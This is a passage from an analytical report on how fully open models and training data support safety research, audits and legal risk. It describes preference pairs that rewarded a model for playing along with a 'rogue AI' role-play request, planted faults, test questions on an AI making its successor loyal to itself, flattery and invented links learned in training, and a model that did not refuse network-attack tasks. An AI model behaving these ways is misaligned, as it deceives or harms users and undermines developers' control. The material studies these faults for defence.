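When Xiao and Aranguri removed the top pairs, harmful answers to requests of this kind fell by 63%. Many of those pairs looked mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the poem was labelled as better than a refusal. Swapping the labels on the top pairs instead of removing them cut harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in school mathematics. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing those from the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84%.

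Ranking the whole dataset this way cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a method based on gradients and $500 for asking another language model to judge each pair. The two more expensive methods did better when the team removed only a few pairs.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often gradient estimates like those in the social-reasoning study are right. The researchers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents contained each fact. With one document per fact, the TRAK method ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. The EK-FAC method fell from 70% to 45%. Simple word matching did well throughout, partly because the invented names made the right documents easy to find.

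Yu and colleagues found two reasons for the errors. The methods average over a whole document when only a few tokens contain the fact. They also give little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. If p is the probability of the correct token, the usual gradient is related to the gradient of the log-odds by:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

When a token's probability is 0.99, the usual gradient is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, so the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing to the score. Switching to log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points. The errors matter for safety work because an unwanted behaviour often comes from many differently worded examples, and the standard methods did worst on these.

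Exact data attribution is possible but takes a lot of computation. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that it requires a separate backward pass through the entire training run for each prediction a researcher wants to explain.

Retraining the model without the highest-ranked training examples is the best check on any ranking, though it can't show that the ranking is complete. If the behaviour disappears, the removed examples mattered. If it persists, the ranking may have been wrong, or the remaining examples may have been enough to cause the behaviour.

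### Predicting what preference data will do

Xiao and Aranguri began with a fault they knew about. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), a larger team at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, tried to predict faults before training. They studied Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

To describe how the two answers in a pair differ, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into tens of thousands of features, many of which match something recognisable, such as the wording of a refusal. They grouped the features into 814 clusters and sorted the pairs into 512 groups with similar content. For each pair and each cluster they calculated u, the share of the cluster's features found in the preferred answer minus the share found in the rejected one. The score for feature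 cluster m in group k is:

Δ(k, m) = (average u inside group k) − (average u outside group k)

A high score means the labels in that group favour the feature more than labels elsewhere do. The subtraction is necessary because preferred answers may simply be longer, and longer answers contain more features of every kind. The team kept only results that pointed the same way in both halves of the data.

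They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, Ai2's post-training data, and compared their predictions with how the model's answers actually changed. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation between feature clusters (R² = 0.9), and 58% for behaviours tied to one kind of prompt. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figures may overstate how well the method predicts behaviour on new prompts.

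Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* correctly predicted that preference training would weaken refusals. Because Ai2 publishes every preference pair, the team could read the ones responsible. In one pair, the prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and to find a dealer in some substance. The preferred answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses. Before training on pairs like this, a model refused to answer a question about illegally modifying a handgun from a user claiming to be a thriller writer. After the training, it tried to answer.

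Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies. They scored each answer by how strongly the model's activity pointed in the refusal direction. For filtering, they removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer most clearly refused and the preferred one complied. For reward shaping, they kept all the pairs but changed the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −log σ(βm + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here m measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, β sets the scale, and σ converts the total into a probability. The refusal scores of the preferred and rejected answers are s⁺ and s⁻, and λ is a negative number. If the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, the added term is positive, so the loss is already low and the model learns little from the pair. If the preferred answer is the refusal, the term is negative and the model learns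 more.

The table gives the average rate of harmful answers, then general accuracy, both in per cent.

| Model | Before preference training | After, original data | After, filtered data | After, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 40.4 | 21.7 / 43.4 | 15.6 / 42.9 | 4.0 / 42.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 / 54.1 | 13.2 / 62.9 | 5.8 / 63.3 | 1.4 / 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 58.8 | 14.3 / 69.8 | 5.1 / 68.8 | 3.4 / 68.9 |
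| Tülu 3 70B (Tülu's own preference data) | 7.4 / 50.7 | 19.7 / 62.3 | 5.0 / 62.2 | 0.3 / 63.1 |

Both remedies kept most of the gain in accuracy. Reward shaping reduced harmful answers the most, but partly because the models refused more requests of every kind. Olmo 3 7B answered 98.0% of a set of harmless requests after ordinary preference training, 93.2% with filtering, and 80.4% with reward shaping. Filtering looks like the better choice for that model. For the two smallest models, the team also reported the best of several settings, which makes the results look better, but for Olmo 3.1 32B it tried only one setting of each remedy.

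The remedies mostly failed on narrower behaviours, which the team tested on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 prompts each.

| Behaviour | Before preference training | After, original data | After, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Flattery of people asking about physics (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Willingness to write one odd kind of fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
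| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable. The fan fiction, in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, shows why the remedies can fail. When the team removed that group of pairs, the score rose slightly, to 3.91. They then found a much larger set of similar stories in the example answers that Ai2 uses before preference training. They could find this likely second source only because Ai2 publishes the data for both stages.

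The team also planted a fault by altering about 5% of the post-training examples to mention goblins. The trained model brought up goblins in about half its responses. Goodfire reports that the method found the altered data and that the remedies worked. This is good evidence that the method can detect a crude, frequent fault, but the flattery and fan fiction were much subtler.

Ai2 presents the study as an example of what a fully open pipeline makes possible, and quotes one of the researchers saying "we didn't have to guess" which part of the pipeline caused an effect. That is fair for the Olmo experiments, but the main test of the predictions used Llama, an open-weight model. The study depended on published post-training data and on weights from before preference training. The researchers didn't need to look at the pretraining text.

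Other safety researchers use the same preference data to build test models, in which they plant a quirk to check whether interpretability tools can find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the tools' success depends strongly on how the quirk was introduced. The more realistic method is to repeat the original preference training with some of the pairs altered, so that the model learns the quirk alongside everything else. Without the original pairs, researchers can only add the quirk after that training.

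### Changing what a model reads about AI

Some unwanted behaviour may start much earlier, in pretraining. The web contains a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that has learned to predict this behaviour from AIs might behave the same way when told that it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea by training versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

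The team trained each version on about 500 billion tokens of public web text and then 50 billion of selected material. For one version, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the web text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations. The documents included news reports, research papers and film plots.

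The test had 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

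| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The case for adding good examples is strong, because the effect carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker, because adding them raised the rate by six points on situations the documents covered and not at all on the others. Removing discussion of AI helped, but it also removed neutral and positive text. The team trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

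Tice and colleagues then gave all the versions the same post-training, based on Ai2's data. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unaltered one. The version trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the unaltered one, so the harm from those documents didn't last. Adding good examples lowered average performance on general tests by two to four points.

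Each full run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or $50,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Xiao and Aranguri assume. The team got most of the benefit much more cheaply by training a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them good examples. After post-training, this model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen good examples throughout. If cost is proportional to the number of tokens, the extra training took about 36 chip-hours and cost under $100.

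Other researchers have had more success by starting early. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents, and the models did best on tests of values when this began with the first token. The study used a different kind of text and different tests, so the best time to intervene is still uncertain. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also uses synthetic documents, in this case to teach models compassion for animals.

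These experiments need different amounts of published material:

| Experiment | Largest model | What an outside team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing harmful answers (Xiao and Aranguri) | 7B | Preference data, and weights from before preference training |
| Predicting and correcting faults (Bhalla and colleagues) | 70B | The same, plus earlier post-training data for the fan fiction |
| Removing text about AI (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9B | A full pretraining corpus and about 20,000 chip-hours per version |
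| Adding good examples at the end (Tice and colleagues) | 6.9B | Base weights and some ordinary training text |

The clearest reason to publish a pretraining corpus is that it lets researchers remove text before training, which other researchers do to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. But the corpus doesn't have to be one that a finished model was trained on. Tice and colleagues mainly used DCLM, a public collection of web text, and any team that can afford the training could do the same.

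### Whether the findings apply to stronger models

The main objection to this research is that it uses models far weaker than the ones people worry about. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't do the long reasoning and tool use needed to test realistically for sabotage, or for whether a model pretends to share its developers' goals during training. How a model chooses between two written options is a poor guide to what a capable agent would do over several days of work.

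The evidence on whether findings carry over is mixed. Preference training increased harmful answers in all four of Goodfire's models, and filtering and reward shaping reduced them every time. The 50-word-limit fault was worse in OLMo 2 32B than in the 7-billion-parameter version that Xiao and Aranguri mainly studied. These results suggest problems in preference data don't disappear as models grow, at least up to 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading closed models are much larger.

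Chen and Bruce W. provide evidence on the other side with a system that forecasts how a model will misbehave after fine-tuning. A language model reads the dataset, and the system combines its rating with how common each failure is and how prone the target model was to it before fine-tuning. This system beat a simple forecaster that used the behavior of weaker models trained on the same data. Results from weaker models were therefore less useful than one might hope, though a better forecaster might make more use of them.

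Tice and colleagues cite earlier work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that pretraining has more influence on later behaviour as model size and the amount of data grow. If so, Tice and colleagues' results could matter more for large models, but they say nobody knows how the effect scales. Ai2's Olmicro models would allow a clean test of the effect of model size, but only among very small models, and Ai2 hasn't released post-trained versions.

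Closed laboratories can also do this research on their own data, and on the models that matter most. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how developers used AI agents to look for odd patterns in a model's replies to greetings and common questions. The agents traced the patterns back through six data pipelines with more than 30 processing stages. In one case, files with sensitive information and repetitive settings had entered the training text. The developers corrected the pipelines and tested the model again. No outsider could have done this, and a company doesn't need Olmo's data to fix its own model.

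The best reply is that outsiders can check research on public data. A company decides which of its findings to publish and can choose its method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the attribution method that supports the claim they want. Critics can run a different method if the data is public, but otherwise they have to trust the company's choice.

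Several outside teams have examined Olmo's post-training data or its effects. The LessWrong study and Goodfire found the same loss of safety after preference training. Tice and colleagues found a different problem in their own preference training, which used about 270,000 pairs based on Ai2's recipe. The 26,000 pairs about safety mostly concerned misuse and toxic language, not deception or power-seeking. Tice and colleagues think this explains why their best model became slightly worse during post-training. Goodfire sells its tools and Ai2 benefits from good publicity, so it is reassuring that people with neither interest also found problems.

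Methods also transfer to other models more easily than findings do. Researchers can't infer what is in Anthropic's or OpenAI's data from the fan fiction in Olmo's, but either company could use Goodfire's procedure on its own preference pairs before training. Public data lets researchers develop such a procedure and measure its errors openly.

A stronger fully open model would help researchers answer some questions that they can't answer with today's models. The clearest example is whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a capable agent more likely to deceive its users. The ATOM Project's argument depends on questions of this kind, but this one would be expensive to answer even with a published corpus. The cost of pretraining grows roughly in proportion to both parameters and tokens, so repeating Tice and colleagues' experiment at the scale of Olmo 3.1 32B would take nearly a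 million chip-hours per version, or about $2.4 million.

In large models, faults that arise in post-training are much cheaper to study than those that arise in pretraining. The Tülu 3 70B experiment combined Meta's weights with Ai2's preference data. A developer could make similar work possible on a far stronger model by publishing its post-training data and the weights from before each post-training stage, without releasing any pretraining text.

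## Auditing with released data, and the legal risk of releasing it

Unlike much safety research, most audits require a model's pretraining text. An audit here means an outsider's check on a claim about what went into a model's training data. A newspaper may want to know whether a developer used its archive, or a hospital may want to know whether the data includes patient records. Publishing the data lets anyone check such claims, but it also shows copyright owners exactly what the developer copied.

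### Finding a phrase among trillions of tokens

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ai2 tool that highlights passages in an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, that data is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all stages of training. Scanning all of it for every answer would take far too long, so the tool searches an index, called infini-gram, that Ai2 builds once in advance.

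The index is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. Identical phrases therefore sit next to each other, as in a dictionary, and a computer can find one by repeatedly halving the list. Even with trillions of entries, this takes only about 40 steps. OlmoTrace uses the index as follows:

1. For each token in the answer, it looks up the rest of the answer from that point on. The whole stretch is almost never in the data, but one of the two entries on either side of its place in the list shares the longest possible opening with it. One search therefore finds the longest match starting at that token.
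2. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones, run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.
3. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, which tend to be long and unusual. An answer of 458 tokens keeps at most 23.
4. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely they fit the question and answer.

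The search took 4.5 seconds on average for answers of about that length.

A match proves that the words are in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the document on screen. When an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in several documents. The model could have learned the fact from any of them, or from pages that word it differently. Some matches are just common phrasing. GPT-4o rated only 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The lack of a match proves little too, since a model can reword its training data.

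This doesn't matter for many audits. A publisher checking whether a developer copied an article only needs to know whether the article is in the released training data, and can search for it there without using the model.

### What audits have found

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) describes an audit of what Olmo 3 7B knows about medicines. Many drug names have an ending that marks their class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics, so a model can sound informed about a drug it knows nothing about. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested 653 drugs by replacing the ending, the rest of the name or both with invented syllables. They then calculated how much of the model's response came from the ending alone:

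ending score = (p_ending − p_invented) / (p_real − p_invented)

Here p_real is the probability the model gives to the expected answer for the real name, p_ending is that probability for an invented name with the real ending ("dimicillin"), and p_invented is that probability for a wholly invented name.

On multiple-choice questions, Olmo's responses to 59% of the drug names were not reliably distinguishable from its responses to invented names, and its responses to another 18% depended mainly on the name's ending. On questions about whether a drug treats a particular condition, the figures were 51% and 12%. This part of the study needed only model weights, and the team found similar patterns in Qwen.

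The team used Olmo's training data to count how often each drug appears. Ai2 says that the rarer a drug was, the more the model relied on the ending of its name, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.21 on the multiple-choice questions and −0.06 on the others, and the second is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The team found a gap in the model's knowledge, but rarity in the training data explains only a little of it.

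Ai2 also lists the reuse of human-written text among the problems its open releases have helped uncover. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) presents the underlying study, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched bestselling self-published novels on Amazon for phrases that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a 4.7-trillion-token snapshot of the web. Among the top 200 sellers in each group, such phrases made up 41.6% of the text in books with substantial AI writing and 37.2% in books with none. Among the top 50, the figures were 45.0% and 37.7%. Prize-winning and shortlisted literary fiction averaged 19.1%.

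The difference is statistically reliable, but most of the overlap occurs without any AI. The study also didn't audit a model's training data, because the researchers didn't know which models had helped write the books. Ai2 quotes Chakrabarty as saying one can tell "with some confidence" that such phrases were taken from books. The paper states more cautiously that its measure can't show that a model copied any particular title.

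Auditors of closed models have to infer what was in the training data. O'Reilly describes a test of OpenAI's models in which a model is given a paragraph from a book and three rewordings of it, and has to pick the original. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so a much higher score suggests that the book was in the training data.

Published data lets researchers find out how often such tests are wrong. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) checks test results against Olmo's data. For 32-billion-parameter models, detection scores were close to a perfect 1.0 on a set of school mathematics problems used in mid-training, but the WildTrace test did barely better than guessing on Olmo 3's preference pairs. Because accuracy varies this much, an auditor can't put much trust in a test that nobody has checked on similar data.

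### Whether the published data is the real data

All these searches depend on the developer having published the data it used. A developer could deliberately leave the pirated books out of the release, or upload the wrong version of a file by mistake, and searching the release would not reveal either problem.

The most direct check is to train the model again. The smallest Olmicro is cheap enough to retrain, but retraining a large model costs as much as the original run, and the new weights would still not exactly match the original ones.

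Checkpoints make it possible to test a small part of the run instead. An auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data that the developer lists for the next stretch, and compares the result with the next published checkpoint. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure the mismatch roughly like this:

error = (distance between the repeated and published checkpoints) / (average distance the two runs moved from the starting checkpoint)

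An error well above what hardware differences produce means that the data or the settings were not as described.

This works only if the auditor knows the order of the training data. EleutherAI published the exact order for its Pythia models. Oba and colleagues did the same for their noise-based Japanese models. They traced 170 sequences from eight points in training, and all of them matched the source documents token for token, which shows that the records describe the source files accurately. To verify that the weights were trained as recorded, someone still has to repeat part of the training.

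Another check takes much less compute and relies on the fact that models predict a text best just after training on it. Choi and colleagues compare the model's loss on a training passage with its average loss on text it has never seen. In their experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, the gap was usually largest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the passage. Testing 1% of the data this way would add about 1.3% to the compute used for training. Finished models also retain some trace of the order of their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) detected this trace in more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and Olmo. In all but six, the probability of getting such a strong result by chance was at most about one in 100 million. The test is meant to catch people using a model without credit, but it could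 also support a developer's account of the model's training data.

Forgery is harder to rule out. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that attackers can build false training logs that pass an earlier kind of check for less than honest training would cost. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a model can then appear both to have been trained on an example and not to have been. To prevent forgery, Choi and colleagues have the developer run every document through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and use the combined codes to shuffle the dataset. Changing one letter anywhere gives a completely different order, so a forger can't arrange false data to fit existing weights.

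The method is much weaker against hidden additions. In one experiment, the team secretly added data to one of a training run's 18 segments. The memory test missed it, because an auditor can't test for undisclosed text. Rerunning the affected segment exposed the addition, but an auditor who reruns two segments at random has only a 2 in 18 chance of choosing that one. A large addition also causes a visible jump in the weights, so the auditor can see which segment to check, but a small one may not. The team acknowledges that the method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of that data during training.

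*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists proving that a developer did *not* use a particular dataset as an unsolved problem. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes attaching signed claims about data and code to the exact model file. A signature shows who made a claim and which file it concerns, but it doesn't solve this problem because a developer can sign a false statement.

Published training data is good evidence of what a developer used, but weak evidence that it used nothing else. A developer has little reason to publish a pirated book it never trained on, so a court can treat the book's presence in the data as close to an admission.

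### Books3 and LAION-5B

EleutherAI, then a volunteer research group, released the Pile, a dataset combining 22 text collections, in December 2020. One of them, Books3, held almost 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. EleutherAI described the Pile's contents openly, and Meta named Books3 as a source in its February 2023 paper on the first Llama model.

That summer a Danish anti-piracy group had Books3 removed from the site that hosted it, and *The Atlantic* published a search tool that let authors look up their own books. In October a group of authors sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI, but later dropped EleutherAI from the case. By then Meta had released Llama 2 and described its training text only as a new mix of publicly available data. Meta may have had several reasons for not naming its sources, but naming Books3 had clearly created legal risk.

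Books3's main host took it down, but copies survived elsewhere, and the models trained on it didn't change. The takedown also made Pythia harder to audit, because researchers could no longer get the complete Pile from its official source. As a more lasting fix, EleutherAI and its partners released a replacement in June 2025, the Common Pile, which is limited to public-domain and openly licensed text.

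In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion web images, with captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it had found more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse through the list, mainly by comparing the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of the suspected images.

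LAION withdrew the dataset immediately. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with help from child-protection organisations that hold lists of such material. People with an old copy could use the new release to clean it. This was a better fix than the one for Books3 because researchers kept nearly all of the dataset, but it didn't change the image generators that companies had already trained on the original.

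Privacy problems were harder to fix because no list of digital fingerprints exists for ordinary family photographs, so somebody has to find each one. In 2024 Human Rights Watch found identifiable photographs of 170 Brazilian children after looking at less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B.

Outsiders found these problems because the datasets were public. Closed datasets may well contain similar material, but the embarrassment and legal costs fall mainly on developers who publish their data. Tools that make audits easier add to that risk. Liu and colleagues warn that one such tool, OlmoTrace, could reveal copyrighted or personal text.

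### Training on a work and republishing it

Under American copyright law, a developer may be allowed to train on a book without being allowed to put it online. Copyright owners control both copying and distribution, but fair use allows some of each without their permission. To decide whether a use is fair, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work was used, and the effect on the market for the original.

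Two federal judges in California ruled in favour of training in June 2025. In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the deal in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). The settlement covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each.

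Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm, but he warned that such training would often be illegal. His main concern was that AI-written books could flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues have since looked for that effect. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books in their Amazon sample that sold in a given quarter grew 19-fold, while revenue grew only 9-fold. Average revenue for books with no detected AI text also fell in seven of eight genres between 2023 and 2025. The study can't show that AI caused the fall, but authors in later cases will have more evidence than those who sued Meta.

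The first appellate ruling came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit upheld a decision against ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a legal search tool using headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw service. The trial judge had found that ROSS infringed 2,243 of them, according to the ABA Journal. ROSS argued that its tool never showed users infringing text, but the Third Circuit rejected its fair-use defence. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that headnotes shouldn't have been protected.

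The ruling doesn't settle whether training a generative model is fair use, because ROSS's tool wasn't generative, as the law firm Sterne Kessler notes. The tool also competed directly with Westlaw, and the court itself called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", as reported in Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Madigan (2026) gives the view of copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Mills goes further and reads the ruling as a general ban on unlicensed training wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which is too broad.

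All these cases were about using works to build a product. Even a complete victory on training would not allow developers to post the books for anyone to download, because a free copy can directly replace a sale. In 2024 another appeals court held that the Internet Archive's free lending of scanned books was not fair use. Republishing is sometimes allowed, usually for a special reason. For example, Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports that a website was likely to win its fair-use defence for posting building codes that had become part of the law.

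Letting people search training data is probably legally safer than letting them download it. In 2015 an appeals court let Google scan millions of books because users could search them but saw only short extracts. OlmoTrace shows about 80 tokens around a match at first and 500 at most, which is much closer to what Google did than what the Internet Archive did. But researchers can't retrain a model from extracts, and Ai2 also offers the full datasets.

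The licence on a dataset gives users less protection than they might expect. Ai2 and others often use the Open Data Commons Attribution licence, which covers rights in the collection as a whole but not in the individual texts, so including a web page in an openly licensed dataset doesn't make the page free to copy.

A fully open developer therefore faces the same legal risk from training as a closed one, plus a second risk from republishing the data, which also gives plaintiffs evidence. At the per-book price of Anthropic's settlement, the books in Books3 would cost almost $600 million. The true figure would be lower, since the settlement covered only books with a timely copyright registration, but a non-profit could not pay even a small part of it.

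### Safer ways to release data

The cleanest solution to the legal risk is to use only text that people may freely share. The Common Pile contains eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, including government documents, old books, research papers and openly licensed code. Its makers trained two seven-billion-parameter models, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. These roughly matched Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of compute. The Common Pile models did well on knowledge and code but worse on some tests of common sense.

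So training only on openly licensed text reduces performance little at that scale, though both Llama models date from 2023. The bigger problem is the quantity of such text. The longer run already had to repeat text, and Marin's 535B model used nine times as many tokens. Licence labels can also be wrong, because people sometimes upload work they don't own and mark it as free to use.

The Apertus project uses a wider range of text and tries to respect website owners' wishes by honouring opt-outs retroactively. Xu and colleagues report that it also removed personally identifiable information from the data for its first models and left out material with restrictive licences. These steps prevent many complaints. However, an opt-out comes from whoever runs a website, who may not own what is on it, so a pirate site that allows crawlers would pass the opt-out check. An owner who opts out after the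 release can keep a page out of the next version, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Apertus and Marin largely publish lists of sources and leave most of the republishing to others who host the data. This reduces the developers' legal risk, but auditors then depend on those hosts to keep the files online.

When developers release only part of their training data, as with NVIDIA's Nemotron and the German model Soofi S, an author may be able to confirm that a book is in the data but can't rule it out. Even a small omission can matter a great deal, because developers tend to withhold the text most likely to cause legal trouble.

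A developer could also give a few vetted auditors full access without releasing anything to the public. Courts already arrange something similar. In the news publishers' case against OpenAI, the publishers' lawyers searched training data on computers that OpenAI supplied. In November 2024 they complained that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their results. Auditors need control of their own records as well as access to the data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that an independent data trust could act as the verifier, but expects commercial developers to be reluctant to hand over training records. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection.

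Cryptography might eventually let auditors check training text without anyone having to show it to them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer first fixes its data and weights in a form that it can't secretly change, and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can then get provably correct answers to their questions without seeing the data or the weights. Such proofs still take far too much computation for large language models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes related methods that would certify only statistical properties of a dataset.

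Vetted access is the best compromise for a specific dispute, such as whether a developer used a newspaper's archive. It would let developers include data they can't lawfully republish, and it wouldn't expose personal records to everyone. But the public has to trust the auditor, and the auditor sees only what the developer provides. Vetted access also doesn't help researchers whose questions nobody anticipated. Stanford's researchers didn't need LAION's permission to look for abuse images, and a developer choosing its own auditors might not have invited them.

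### What disclosure laws require

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data, although neither requires them to publish it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty in August 2026. The Act exempts open-source developers from some other paperwork but not from this summary. Xu and colleagues say the first Apertus release included documentation based on the official template.

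California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since 2022, and requires a "high-level summary" of the training data covering twelve points. The law sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and force the company to speak. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026.

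| An auditor's question | Full release | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this book or article in the data? | Yes, by searching | No answer | No answer |
| Which public datasets did the developer use? | All, with versions | Large ones by name | Sources or owners, in summary |
| Which websites did it copy? | Every page | The top 10% of domains by amount of content (fewer for small firms) | No list of sites required |
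| How much text did it use? | Exact count | A broad range, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | A general range |
| Is there personal information? | Anyone can search for it | No direct answer | Yes or no |
| Can an outsider repeat the training? | Yes, with the code and recipe | No | No |

The summaries are most useful when a developer has used a well-known public dataset. If Meta had listed the Pile, anyone could have found Books3 inside it. A private library of pirated books would be much harder to spot, because a developer could describe it in general terms without naming any titles. An author would again have to test whether the model recognises a paragraph, or sue for access to the data.

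## What released data adds to the risk of misuse

People can search published training data for dangerous information, just as an author can search it for a copied book. Publishing data and code could also make it easier to train a model without safeguards, or to tamper with the text that future models learn from. The seriousness of these risks depends on how much harm people could already do with the weights alone.

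### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues discuss the idea as a way to assess open-weight models. A fully open model needs two such comparisons. If R is the expected harm to society:

risk added by open weights = R(weights public) − R(closed access only)

risk added by open data = R(weights and data public) − R(weights public)

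Open weights can add a lot of risk if the model is capable. A company that sells access to a model can monitor users, block those who abuse it and correct a fault for everyone at once. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Anyone can download a copy and train the refusals out of it, and the developer can't recall that copy. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

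In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a computer network. TechInformed reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the best earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it network access. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 did not refuse these tasks, so an attacker would not have needed to remove its safeguards.

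Marginal risk has a weakness as a guide to policy because small increases compound. If each of twenty releases raises the risk by 5%, each looks acceptable compared with the one before, but together they raise the risk to more than two and a half times its original level.

Publishing a model's training data doesn't make the model more capable, so any extra harm has to come from something people can do with the data, code or recipe that they couldn't do with the weights. In their chapter on open-weight models, Bengio and colleagues list benefits of sharing training data but no separate risk from it.

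### Dangerous text that is already public

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, so most of the dangerous text in a published corpus is already online. A corpus still makes some of it easier to get, because it preserves pages that their owners have since deleted, and people can search a downloaded copy without leaving a record with a search engine.

Released training data offers small advantages to someone planning serious harm. A corpus of trillions of tokens mixes sound research with errors and fiction, and finding a passage is much easier than knowing whether it is right. The person would also need materials, equipment and practical skill.

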